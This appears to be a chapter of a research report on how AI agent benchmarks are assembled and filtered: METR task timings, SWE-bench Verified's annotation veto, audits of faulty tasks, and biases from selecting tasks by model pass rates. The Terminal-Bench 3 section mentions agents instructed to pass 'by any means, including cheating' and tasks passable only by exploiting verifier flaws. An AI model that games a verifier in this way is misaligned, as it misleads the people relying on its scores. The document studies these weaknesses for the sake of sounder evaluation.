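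The first version of METR's task set had 170 tasks. Most of the longer ones, 97, came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven were eight-hour research problems from a set called RE-Bench. HCAST had nothing short enough to measure models as weak as GPT-2, so METR wrote 66 tasks that take a few seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Tasks this short would be hard to find among GitHub issues.

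METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 HCAST tasks that had since passed METR's quality checks and removed 15 old tasks, bringing the total to 228. It also revised 53 tasks. The number of tasks in the full set that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, which it calls a natural result of updating the pool without rigid selection criteria.

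### People who fail do not count

METR pays skilled people to do tasks so it can measure how long they take. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR recruits these people mainly through its staff's professional contacts. They need a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities or more than three years of relevant experience, and they must pass a qualifying task. They work in the same environment as the agents and earn bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), an outside analysis, puts the typical number of attempts at about four per task.

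The task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours, the square root of one times four. A third person who gives up after six hours does not change the figure.

In the original suite, only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, though an appendix to the paper gives the number of HCAST attempts as about 460. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures when estimating task length because some people lacked the right expertise, and the pay encouraged them to guess or to give up early and move on to a task with better prospects. But they acknowledge that counting only successes makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. As a result, agents get too little credit for completing these tasks.

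If METR rated its human workers the way it rates models, their time horizon would be about an hour and a half, even though it paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that even imperfect human failure rates make a better comparison than a fixed 50% target. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tries a partial correction by lengthening a task's estimated time when the human success rate is low.

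Another bias works in the opposite direction, because the people METR hires are new to each task and need longer than people who do similar work every day. On a handful of real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Adding simple comments to ten files, for example, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93. For this reason, METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

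METR has measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relies on estimates for the rest. Estimates can be far off. Kwa and colleagues had people attempt four SWE-bench Verified tasks that annotators had put at under 15 minutes, and the attempts took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The annotators had, however, assumed an engineer who already knew the code a little. Since May 2026, METR's results page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

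Tasks were also selected by whether people could complete them. Kwa and colleagues had someone complete each task in the original suite at least once to confirm that it was possible. They also dropped five of the 71 very short tasks they had written because more than one person failed them. The scale therefore leaves out problems that no skilled person who tried them could solve.

### How messy the tasks are

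Kwa and colleagues also tried to measure how far their tasks differ from real work. Two contractors and a researcher rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 yes-or-no "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes by itself, whether a mistake could be irreversible and whether the agent lacks an easy way to check its answer. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

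Agents did worse on the messier tasks. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8%, compared with what the task's length would predict. But agents improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both groups. The 8% may overstate the effect of messiness in general, because the researchers chose factors they expected to cause trouble for the models of the time.

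Making a task messier for people can make it easier for an agent. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues took a task about finding a fact in a folder of reports, scrambled the file and folder names, and removed the report's name from the instruction. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, yet the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%. The original instruction had used the name "AR report", but the file name contained "ARA report". The model often searched for "AR report", found nothing and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked through the folder more widely.

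These ratings cover the original suite, not the tasks METR added in 2026. No task scored above 8, so Kwa and colleagues could not measure how agents do on work as messy as a research paper.

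## Checking by hand that every task can be solved

A reference solution proves that somebody solved the problem, but that person may have known more than the agent will. Developers who fix a bug on GitHub can question the person who reported it and agree on details with each other, while the agent usually gets only the original report. Some benchmark builders therefore pay people to read each task and judge whether an agent could solve it from the information provided. The best-known check of this kind produced SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI released in August 2024.

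### A fix that nobody could guess

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library for Python. A user noticed that one of the library's text-processing tools accepts an option called `copy` but ignores it. The user's report links to two lines of code and ends with the question "Is there anything I am missing?"

The SWE-bench task scikit-learn-14520 concerns an option, `copy`, that has no effect. An agent might sensibly make the option work, but it would fail the task, because scikit-learn's developers decided to retire the option instead. Their test checks for a warning, in their exact words, that `copy` is unused, has been deprecated since version 0.22 and will be removed in version 0.24. They chose that wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent cannot see. The task passed SWE-bench's automatic filters because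 the developers' fix passes their own test.

OpenAI had a particular reason to remove such tasks, because it used SWE-bench to help judge how dangerous its models might be. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model's ability to do software work autonomously counted towards its risk level. Impossible tasks make a model look less capable than it is, which is a worse mistake in a risk assessment than making it look more capable.

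### Three readers, each with a veto

OpenAI had 93 developers with Python experience review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Its own engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them to test applicants. The developers were not necessarily experts in the twelve projects the tasks came from, but they had time to get to know the code.

Three developers labelled each task separately. They rated the issue description and the fail-to-pass tests from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe). *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) describes the levels. A description gets a 1 if some details are missing but an experienced developer could infer a sensible solution, and a 2 if it is vague enough to allow several interpretations. Tests get a 1 if they might reject an unusual solution, and a 2 if they reject several reasonable ones. The developers could also report any other major problem.

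OpenAI used the most severe of the three labels, so a single 2 or 3 on either question was enough to remove a task. At least one developer flagged the description in 38.3% of tasks and the tests in 61.1%. Counting other problems too, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 539. Oliva and colleagues estimate that the labelling took 2,265 hours, or about four and a half hours for each of the 500 tasks in the final set.

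A rule that lets any one of three people veto a task is good at catching faults. If each person notices a given fault 70% of the time, independently of the others, at least one will notice it 97.3% of the time. A majority vote would catch it only 78.4% of the time.

The veto also removes many sound tasks. Suppose each reader independently has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a sound task. The chance that all three pass it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the benchmark loses 27.1% of its sound tasks. A majority vote would lose 2.8%. The three readers probably have trouble with the same sentences, which would make the veto's loss smaller, though it cannot be less than the 10% that a single reader would remove.

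The losses are also uneven. Suppose a set has 100 sound tasks with detailed descriptions and 100 with terse descriptions that a good engineer could still work from. If each reader wrongly flags 5% of the detailed tasks and 30% of the terse ones, about 86 detailed tasks remain but only 34 terse ones. The terse tasks' share of the set falls from half to 29%.

OpenAI acknowledged that its filter was probably "overzealous" but accepted this to be more confident in the remaining tasks. The SWE-bench website now describes those tasks as "solvable given the available information".

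### How often the readers agreed

OpenAI published all of its labels, so other researchers could see how much depended on the veto. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) uses only the tasks on which all three readers agreed. Its counts imply that all three flagged only 61 of the roughly 651 tasks flagged for their descriptions. For the other 590 or so, at least one trained developer thought the description was clear enough to work from. The readers agreed more often about the tests, where all three flagged 321 of about 1,038 flagged tasks.

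When only one of the three developers flagged a task, that developer may have spotted an unstated requirement that the other two missed. But the labels clearly depended heavily on who read the task. Oliva and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.24 for the descriptions and 0.41 for the tests.

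They had also tried the procedure themselves. Seven software engineering researchers spent 882 hours labelling 840 tasks from another collection, with two people on each task. They met at least weekly to discuss their disagreements, yet their agreement never reached the minimum of 0.67 they had set. Agreement about the tests ranged from about zero to 0.39, depending on the week. All seven reported burnout, and the team built an automatic labelling tool instead.

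Other builders have adopted OpenAI's guidelines but changed how they combine labels. For *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), two annotators labelled each task and then agreed on a single answer. This process kept 1,632 of 2,456 tasks, or 66%, about twice the share OpenAI kept under its veto rule. The tasks come from different projects and programming languages, so the less strict rule may explain only part of the difference.

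### Where the long tasks went

The developers in OpenAI's check also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer. They put 22.2% of the 1,699 tasks at more than an hour, but only 45 of the 500 tasks (9%) in SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI did not intend to drop long tasks. When it cut the roughly 539 tasks that passed the check down to 500, it kept as many of the long ones as it could and chose the rest at random. If the 45 long tasks in the final set are all the long ones that passed, about 12% of long tasks passed the check, compared with 37% of shorter ones.

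Part of the reason is probably that a large fix involves more decisions, and readers can flag a task for any decision that the tests check but the issue doesn't mention. The averages in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* fit this explanation. The reference solution changed an average of 78 lines in tasks where all three readers found the tests unfair, compared with 14 where all three found them fair. It changed an average of 74 lines in tasks whose descriptions all three found unclear, compared with 26 in tasks with clear descriptions.

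In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) report that Django's share of the tasks also rose, from 37% in SWE-bench to nearly half in SWE-bench Verified. They cite an Amazon analysis that classes 87% of the tasks as bug fixes and 9% as feature requests. They consider the selection necessary but think it left a "somewhat biased subset" of programming work, in which issues are clearly written and have an unambiguous solution.

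GPT-4o solved 16% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of those in Verified. OpenAI accepted that easier tasks might explain some of the increase, so it compared pass rates within each difficulty class. The rates rose within the classes, most clearly in the two with the shortest tasks, which contain most of the benchmark. A shift from long tasks to short ones therefore doesn't explain the whole increase.

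A rough calculation supports OpenAI on this point. Suppose GPT-4o had solved none of the tasks that take over an hour. To score 16% overall, it would have had to solve 20.6% of the shorter tasks, which made up 77.8% of the set. At the same success rate, it would score 18.7% on a set where 91% of the tasks are short. Having fewer long tasks can therefore account for at most about three of the 17 points. A shift among the shorter tasks, from 50-minute jobs to five-minute ones, could account for a few more.

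But the comparison cannot show whether the removed tasks were impossible or only unclear. OpenAI asked its developers to estimate how long a fix would take, assuming the task had no faults, so a vague request that needed ten lines of code went in the same class as a precise request of the same length. Removing the vague one raises the pass rate for that class, even if a good engineer could have worked out what the user wanted. OpenAI describes the rise as consistent with removing impossible tasks, but it is just as consistent with removing tasks that were harder because they were vague.

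### Faults that got through

Brand and Denain thought that the check, which removed two thirds of the tasks, had left a mostly valid set. They estimated that 5% to 10% of the remaining tasks were invalid. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that all five leading agents had failed, and judged 14 invalid. This suggests that about 6% of the benchmark consists of invalid tasks that none of the five could solve. Applying the same rate to tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved brought the total to 10%.

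Confidence that the tasks could be solved rested partly on project maintainers having merged every fix. But the maintainers, including the scikit-learn developers, were approving the code and had no reason to ask whether a stranger could have written it from the bug report alone.

OpenAI's audit of February 2026 found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and in 18.8% they checked for behavior that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had assorted problems.

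The second type can arise when one pull request fixes several issues. The task sympy-18199 comes from a change to a SymPy function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The change resolved three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the agent sees only the issue about a missing root of zero. OpenAI's models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two.

The auditors looked only at tasks that o3 had failed at least some of the time in 64 attempts, and such tasks are more likely to be faulty. But even the minimum of 16% for the whole benchmark is well above Brand and Denain's estimate. OpenAI's audit covered more tasks and used more reviewers, so its figure is probably more accurate.

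Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, examined all 500 tasks in Verified, including those that agents usually pass. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task counted as faulty only if both models answered no. On tasks that earlier evidence had already classified as faulty or sound, this method flagged 89% of the faulty ones and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of the Verified tasks, or 23%.

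One of the 117 is about a Django date selector that crashes if someone enters an enormous year. The issue's only request is that the crash be fixed, but the test requires the selector to return the text "0-0-0". A fix that returned the date as entered, as the selector already does with other invalid dates, would fail.

| Review | Tasks examined | Faulty among those | Implied share of all 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
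| Brand and Denain | 40 of the 85 that five leading agents all failed | 35% | 5% to 10% |
| OpenAI | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 59.4% | at least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500, with language models as judges | 23% | 23% |

The reviews define a fault slightly differently. Aggarwal and Hu count a task as faulty if its tests would reject even one reasonable fix, including when most developers would choose the fix that passes. Their judges also could not see the project's code, which sometimes settles details the issue leaves open.

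To test the flags, the researchers collected 2,186 failed fixes for the flagged tasks from 30 leading entries on the benchmark's public leaderboard. A language model loosened the tests where it rated them too strict, and 61% of the fixes then passed. Some of these fixes may still be wrong, since a looser test lets more bad code through. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had objected to, 29% of the failed fixes for those tasks also passed.

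Their data also show how many sound tasks a veto can remove. Of 94 tasks known to be sound, one judge wrongly flagged 17, and the other flagged 4 of the same 17. Their rule removed a task only if both judges flagged it, so it removed 4 sound tasks. OpenAI's rule, under which one flag is enough, would have removed 17.

These faults also make very high scores hard to interpret. An agent that failed all 82 tasks OpenAI found faulty could score no more than 83.6%. Yet one of the smaller models tested in *SWE-at-Scale* scored 97.0%. It failed only about 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have guessed what the tests required, inferred it from the surrounding code or memorized it during training.

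### Repairing tasks instead of deleting them

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose builders had written detailed requirements for each task. OpenAI then audited Pro's 731 public tasks, using an automatic filter on the instructions, the tests and the agents' attempts to pick out 286 tasks for closer review.

OpenAI reviewed these 286 tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents examined each task with access to its code and could run the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. With this method, OpenAI judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 were broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any faults there are missing from both counts.

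The engineers named overly lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the pipeline. Lenient tests raise scores by accepting incomplete fixes, while overly strict tests lower them. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro on 8 July 2026. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

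In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the benchmark instead. They discarded 89 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642, and made individual repairs to 391. More than half of the repairs concerned the grading software or the environment. Another 119 dealt with requirements that the tests enforced but the instructions left out, mostly by adding a short statement to the instructions. In one of these tasks, the agent had to work out a program's name from its folder. The test required "Sample", but agents that followed the instructions returned "Sample.app". The repair added an instruction to remove the ending.

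Dan and colleagues also tested whether people could solve their rewritten tasks. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to write a working change from the new instructions alone, and the rewritten task went into the benchmark only if that change passed the hidden tests. This is much better evidence that a task can be solved than the judgment of someone who has only read it, but it takes more work.

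Repairing a task keeps its subject and difficulty, so fewer long tasks should disappear than under OpenAI's veto, but it removes the vagueness of the original request. After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, which is strong evidence that it can carry out detailed instructions. That score can't show how often it would have noticed a missing detail.

### Why every task is supposed to be solvable

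UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, a one-page summary of the criteria that Zhu and colleagues developed, turns the demand for solvable tasks into a formal rule: "Each task is verified to be solvable".

Checking that every task can be solved matters because a failure should mean that the agent lacks the ability being tested. Every agent fails an impossible task, so we learn nothing about any of them from the result. If a task can be solved only by guessing the right wording, the agents that pass may just be lucky. Zhu and colleagues recommend looking into easy tasks that agents consistently fail, because these may be impossible.

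The rule is harder to apply than it sounds. Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified full marks for solvability because each task has a GitHub issue and a matching pull request. But scikit-learn-14520 also has both. A pull request shows that the project's developers could solve the problem with everything they knew, and the agent knows less. Dan and colleagues had a newcomer work from the instructions alone, which comes much closer to testing what the rule is meant to guarantee.

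Zhu and colleagues also treat ambiguous tasks as unsolvable. They marked down WebArena and BIRD, a set of database questions, because the builders had not fully checked the tasks for ambiguity. A builder who follows their checklist will therefore remove or rewrite unclear requests.

A benchmark can include impossible requests if its builder decides in advance how the agent should handle them. Some airline tasks in τ-bench ask for changes that the airline's policy forbids, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench full marks for solvability. The solvability rule does exclude requests that nobody has yet shown to be possible or impossible. People make such requests whenever they ask an agent to fix a bug without knowing its cause.

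This tradeoff was probably worthwhile for OpenAI's original purpose. A company that wants to know whether a model could do dangerous work by itself should not let badly written tests make the model look less capable than it is. But a company deciding whether to let an agent handle its incoming bug reports also needs to know how the agent does on reports like the ones OpenAI's readers removed, because it will receive many of them.

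OpenAI released its labels for all 1,699 tasks, so researchers can still run agents on the roughly 1,160 it rejected, but many of those tasks would need a new grading method. For example, an agent might respond to the scikit-learn report by asking whether `copy` should be made to work or be removed. A careful colleague might do the same, but the agent would fail the existing test.

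## Keeping or dropping tasks by how models score on them

Reviewers who read a task can only estimate how hard agents will find it, so many builders run models on the candidate tasks and use the results to decide which ones to keep. Some drop the tasks that models already solve, some drop those that no model solves, and others keep only those in between. Each filter has a practical purpose, but each also changes the score, sometimes by an amount unrelated to how good the models are.

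### Dropping what models already solve

A task that every model passes costs money to run and doesn't help tell the models apart. A benchmark full of such tasks can't measure later improvement.

Builders differ in how strictly they apply this filter. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 very hard academic questions and rejected any that leading models answered correctly. Contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of hard questions with exact answers, could submit a question only if at most three of five chosen models got it right. The *OmniStepBench* filter, described earlier, used three attempts by a single model, Qwen3.5-27B.

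In *HealthAgentBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a milder rule for their medical tasks, such as correcting an X-ray report or finding errors in patient records. They dropped a category of tasks only if every agent they tried passed every task in it, so an easy task could stay if its category also had harder ones. In the final set of 75 tasks, GPT-6 Astra passes all 11 that involve building a predictive model, while the best overall score is 57.3%.

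### A score that rises on its own

Agents don't give the same result on every attempt, so a filter based on one attempt keeps some tasks only because the model was unlucky. Suppose a builder has 200 candidate tasks. A model passes 100 of them half the time and never passes the other 100, so its true pass rate is 25%. The builder runs the model once on each task and keeps the ones it fails. That leaves about 150 tasks, about 50 from the first group and all 100 from the second.

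The model's recorded score on these 150 tasks is 0%, because the builder kept only its failures. On a second run, the same model will pass about half of the 50 tasks it failed by chance, so its score will rise to about 17% (25 out of 150) with no change in ability.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A group chosen for a bad result usually does better next time, because some of its members were only unlucky. If the builder keeps a task only after *n* failures in a row, a task with pass rate *p* has a chance of (1 − *p*)^*n* of staying. The model's expected score on a new run is then

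Σ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* / Σ (1 − *p*)^*n*

where both sums run over all the candidate tasks. With three failures required instead of one, only about 12 or 13 of the unlucky tasks remain, and the expected score on a new run is about 6%. More screening runs shrink the false gain but cost more.

This matters when people cite a benchmark as evidence of rapid progress. If the old model scored 0% at launch and a new model scores 17% six months later, the new model may be no better. To find out, somebody has to run the old model again on the finished benchmark and compare that score with the new model's 17%.

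Phan and colleagues saw a small version of the effect. They kept exact-answer questions only if every model they tested answered them incorrectly, yet the same models scored slightly above zero when tested on those questions again.

*OmniStepBench* kept only single-step tasks that Qwen3.5-27B had passed at most twice in three screening attempts, so the model's average on them in screening could not have been above 67%. In the final results, it scores 85.8% on the single-step text tasks. Luck could produce this gap, because a task that the model passes 90% of the time has a 27% chance of surviving the filter. The final runs may also have used different tools or scoring from the screening runs, which could explain some of the gap.

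*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes an apparent gain that came mostly from how the test was selected. The researchers trained a small language model in rounds and tested it on an exam they had selected using the starting model's answers. The model seemed to improve after the first round. They then drew a fresh exam of 2,340 computer programs without looking at those answers. On this exam, the model's score went from 8.3% to 8.7% after the first round, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Later rounds produced a real improvement, raising the score to 16.7%.

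The fresh exam also shows where the false gain came from. After the first round, the model's success rate fell by 37 percentage points on the items it had originally got right and rose by 4 points on those it had got wrong. An exam made up only of its old mistakes would have shown only the rise. Retesting the starting model would not have revealed the problem, because it gave identical results when the researchers ran it twice, whereas even a little training changed which items it got right.

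### Models that helped choose the tasks

Fresh runs remove the effect of luck, but a filter can also put a model at a lasting disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each solve 60 of 200 tasks on every run, with 40 tasks in common, so both score 30%. If the builder drops the 60 tasks that A solves, A scores 0% on the remaining 140 on every run, while B still solves 20 of them and scores 14%. B now scores higher than A only because the builder used A for the filtering.

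Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four sets of language questions with one model after another and compared the scores of 18 language models of the time. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model filtered it. Each model except the weakest fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the same underlying model. The order of the other models also depended on which model did the filtering, but many scores were close together near chance level, so a few questions could move a model several places.

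Using a panel of many models reduces the damage. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, worked out how much a panel member's own vote lowers its score. Suppose a task stays only if fewer than half of the panel solve it. One member's vote matters only when one more solve would remove the task, so the task stays if that member fails it and goes if that member solves it. A model's vote therefore can't raise its own score on the remaining tasks, as long as the builder scores the same answers used to filter them.

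On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, voting lowered a model's score by an average of 4.07 percentage points with eight models on the panel and 0.39 points with 96. On the exam-style questions of MMLU, it lowered the score by an average of 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64.

Li also scored the BigCodeBench panel on answers to a reworded version of each task. These answers had not been used in the vote. About a third of the loss remained, so roughly two thirds had come from the particular answers used in the vote. When four of the eight panel members came from one model family, other models in that family also lost a little, 0.66 points compared with similar models from other families.

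These losses need not change the order of models. On BigCodeBench-Hard, whose builders kept tasks that fewer than half of their panel solved, Li found no clear reversal in 11,628 pairs of models. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU whose builders filtered the questions with eight models. When Li compared the retained MMLU questions with the full set, he found 36 clear reversals. In every one, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2, the family that supplied four of the eight filtering models. This evidence comes from questions and short programming tasks, not agent tasks. But the loss is presumably close to its largest when the builder of an agent benchmark filters with one to five models.

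Builders can keep their screening runs out of the scores. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests whether office agents check that a request is authorized before acting on it. Zhao and Lin used model trials to choose and harden 100 tasks, and meant to score only new runs. An audit found that 110 of the 1,100 results still came from runs made during construction. Replacing them changed the average by only 0.3 points, with a margin of error of about three points either way. Those runs had been used to confirm tasks, which may be why bad luck had lowered their scores so little.

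Rerunning the models doesn't change which tasks were chosen, so Zhao and Lin also wrote 42 separate tasks and fixed them before any tested model had tried them. On the 24 used in their main experiment, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 93.1% of the time, compared with 59.8% on the hardened set. Gemini 4 Neon succeeded 79.2% of the time on the 24 tasks and 59.3% on the hardened set. The filter accounts for an unknown part of these differences, because the hardened tasks are also in Chinese and most spread the request over several messages, while the separate tasks are in English.

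### Dropping what no model solves

Researchers learn little about why agents fail, or which of two methods works better, from a task that every agent fails. Lu, Li and Huo (2025), in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, built 34 tasks in web crawling, data analysis and file handling to study the causes of failure. They checked that an agent could solve each task at least partly, and left out tasks that were too difficult or unsolvable. Three agent programs running on two OpenAI models then completed about half of the tasks.

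This is a sensible set for studying failures, 104 of which Lu and colleagues examined in detail. But the 50% completion rate doesn't estimate how often agents succeed at such work, because they had removed the jobs the agents would certainly have failed.

This filter can also produce false scores, in the opposite direction. If the builder with 200 candidates drops every task that the model fails once, about 50 tasks remain. The model's recorded score is 100%, but it scores about 50% on a new run. The builder has also removed the tasks that a better model could have been the first to solve.

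*FUSE* (2026) applies the filter to questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. The paper compares ways to pick the best of 50 answers, and it excludes questions where all 50 are wrong because no method could pick a right one. On the 649 questions in the subset, a single answer was right 52.1% of the time. Most of the increase over the near-zero scores of 2025 is probably due to better models, but some of it comes from removing the questions they still couldn't answer.

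### Keeping the middle

Running one agent through seven common benchmarks costs around $800 in model fees, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026). To reduce this cost, the paper proposes testing new agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts passed. The idea comes from the theory behind school exams. If an agent has a chance *p* of passing a task, the result gives an amount of information about its ability proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and only 0.05 at 95%.

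The study used results from eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds (the software around a model that runs its tools). On seven of the benchmarks, the rule cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%, and the combined total fell from 1,006 to 373. SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, had only four tasks in the middle range, which was too few to use.

Ndzomga compared the ranking from each reduced set of tasks with the ranking from the full benchmark, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.910 for tasks of middle difficulty, 0.894 for the easiest tasks, 0.816 for a random choice of the same size and 0.638 for the hardest tasks. When nearly every agent fails nearly every task, a few successes determine the ranking. A benchmark builder who keeps only the tasks that models fail will probably get unreliable rankings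 for the same reason.

The advantage over random choice is smaller than it looks, because those averages include SciCode, where a random choice means drawing just four tasks. Without SciCode, the averages are about 0.94 for the middle tasks and 0.88 for random ones. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had by far the most agents, the figure was 0.980 for both. The stronger argument for the rule is that a single random draw can give a much lower correlation. On Online Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, the correlations for random draws ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

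Dropping tasks can change agents' scores a lot even when it preserves their ranking. For example, a benchmark might have 40 easy, 30 middling and 30 hard tasks. One agent passes 95% of the easy tasks, 50% of the middling ones and 5% of the hard ones, for a total of 54.5%. A better agent passes 100%, 80% and 10%, for a total of 67%. If the benchmark keeps only the middling tasks, the agents score 50% and 80%, so their order stays the same but the gap between them grows from 12.5 points to 30.

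Ndzomga therefore advises benchmark operators to publish only rankings from a reduced set, or to publish an estimate of the full score with its uncertainty. The reduced set also goes out of date, because tasks that half of the agents pass this year may be easy for all of them next year. It preserves the ranking on the original benchmark, whose tasks Ndzomga calls a convenience sample, so if the original left out vague requests, the reduced set leaves them out too.

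### Terminal-Bench 3 and the tasks no agent passed

Dropping solved tasks also raises the share of faulty tasks among those left. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks are broken and impossible to pass. If models solve 80% of the 950 sound tasks and the builder drops those, 190 sound tasks remain and the broken ones make up 21% of the set. If models solve 95%, more than half of the remaining tasks are broken. Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their language questions. The stronger the model they filtered with, the less often human annotators had agreed on the answers to the remaining questions.

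*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* gives the most detailed record of this problem, drawn from the construction of Terminal-Bench 3. It covers 1,081 submissions, 639 scored tasks and 28,801 trials, which cost $105,933 in agent time. In 21,219 of the trials, an agent simply attempted the task. In another 4,668, the agent was told to pass by any means, including cheating. The rest were control runs, 1,605 with the reference solution and 1,309 with no solution.

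No agent passed 125 of the tasks in an ordinary attempt. The researchers put each of these tasks through a series of checks and gave it the first label that fitted:

| Check, in order | Label | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the reference solution fail? | Broken reference solution | 14 |
| Did technical breakdowns cause at least half of the failed attempts? | Infrastructure failure | 8 |
| Is there firm evidence that agents can pass through a flaw in the verifier? | Passable only by exploiting the verifier | 4 |
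| Is there at least one run of the reference solution, and did every such run pass? | Certified-unsolved candidate | 78 |
| None of these | Undecided | 21 |

The order matters because a task with both a broken reference solution and an unreliable server counts only as broken. For the verifier check, the researchers required a surviving file or other product of the run that defeated the test, so merely opening the verifier's files did not count.

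Two of the 125 tasks show that a score of 0% can have very different causes. On `iron-codex`, agents failed all 33 trials. The reference solution passes, and in half of them the agent produced more than 275,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models write), so the agents were at least working on something. On `pipeline-tied-weights`, all 18 ordinary attempts broke down for technical reasons before the agent had done any substantial work, so it is still unknown whether agents can do that task.

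The 78 certified tasks are those with a working reference solution and no sign of the other faults. Of the 125 tasks, 85 had a reference solution that had passed at least once. Removing tasks with infrastructure failures leaves 79, and removing one more with a flawed verifier leaves 78. If the reference solution must also have run at least twice, only 25 remain.

The other 53 tasks each have only one reference run on record, rather than a failed second run. One pass shows that the solution can work, but not that the task behaves the same way every time. If an unstable server made a reference solution pass only 80% of the time, one run would miss the problem 80% of the time. Two runs would still miss it 64% of the time, so even requiring two passes is fairly lenient.

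The same agents may also solve some of the 78 "unsolved" tasks on a new run, as happened with the unlucky tasks in the 200-task example. The scored tasks had about 33 ordinary attempts each on average. An agent with a 5% chance of passing a task on each attempt would still fail all 33 about 18% of the time.

The labels also involve some judgment. The majority vote of a panel of automatic judges matched the hand-assigned label in 41 of 53 disputed trials. Moving the threshold for infrastructure failures up or down changed the label of only one to three tasks.

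For tasks that agents passed at least once, the researchers also measured difficulty by the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt. The median was 24,829 for rarely passed tasks and 12,388 for tasks passed more often. Part of this difference would appear even if the tasks took equally long, because the shortest of thirty successful attempts will usually be shorter than the shortest of two.

### What the reviewers turned away

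Submitters or reviewers closed 555 of the submissions without adding them to the benchmark. A language model read each review discussion once and chose one main reason for the rejection. The average pass rate varied widely with the reason:

| Main reason for rejection | Average pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| Too easy | 64% |
| Quality or missing information about the task | 45% |
| Verifier open to cheating | 41% |
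| Broken or changes from run to run | 18% |
| Ambiguous or incomplete instructions | 17% |
| Too hard, or tests fitted to one solution | 10% |

Nobody checked all of the labels by hand, and each submission got only one reason even if it had several faults, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the large differences show why a builder can't select tasks by pass rate alone. Ambiguous tasks and broken tasks have almost the same average pass rate, and many sound but difficult tasks would score about the same. Most tasks with a verifier open to cheating, which average 41%, would look like good middle-range tasks under the 30% to 70% rule.

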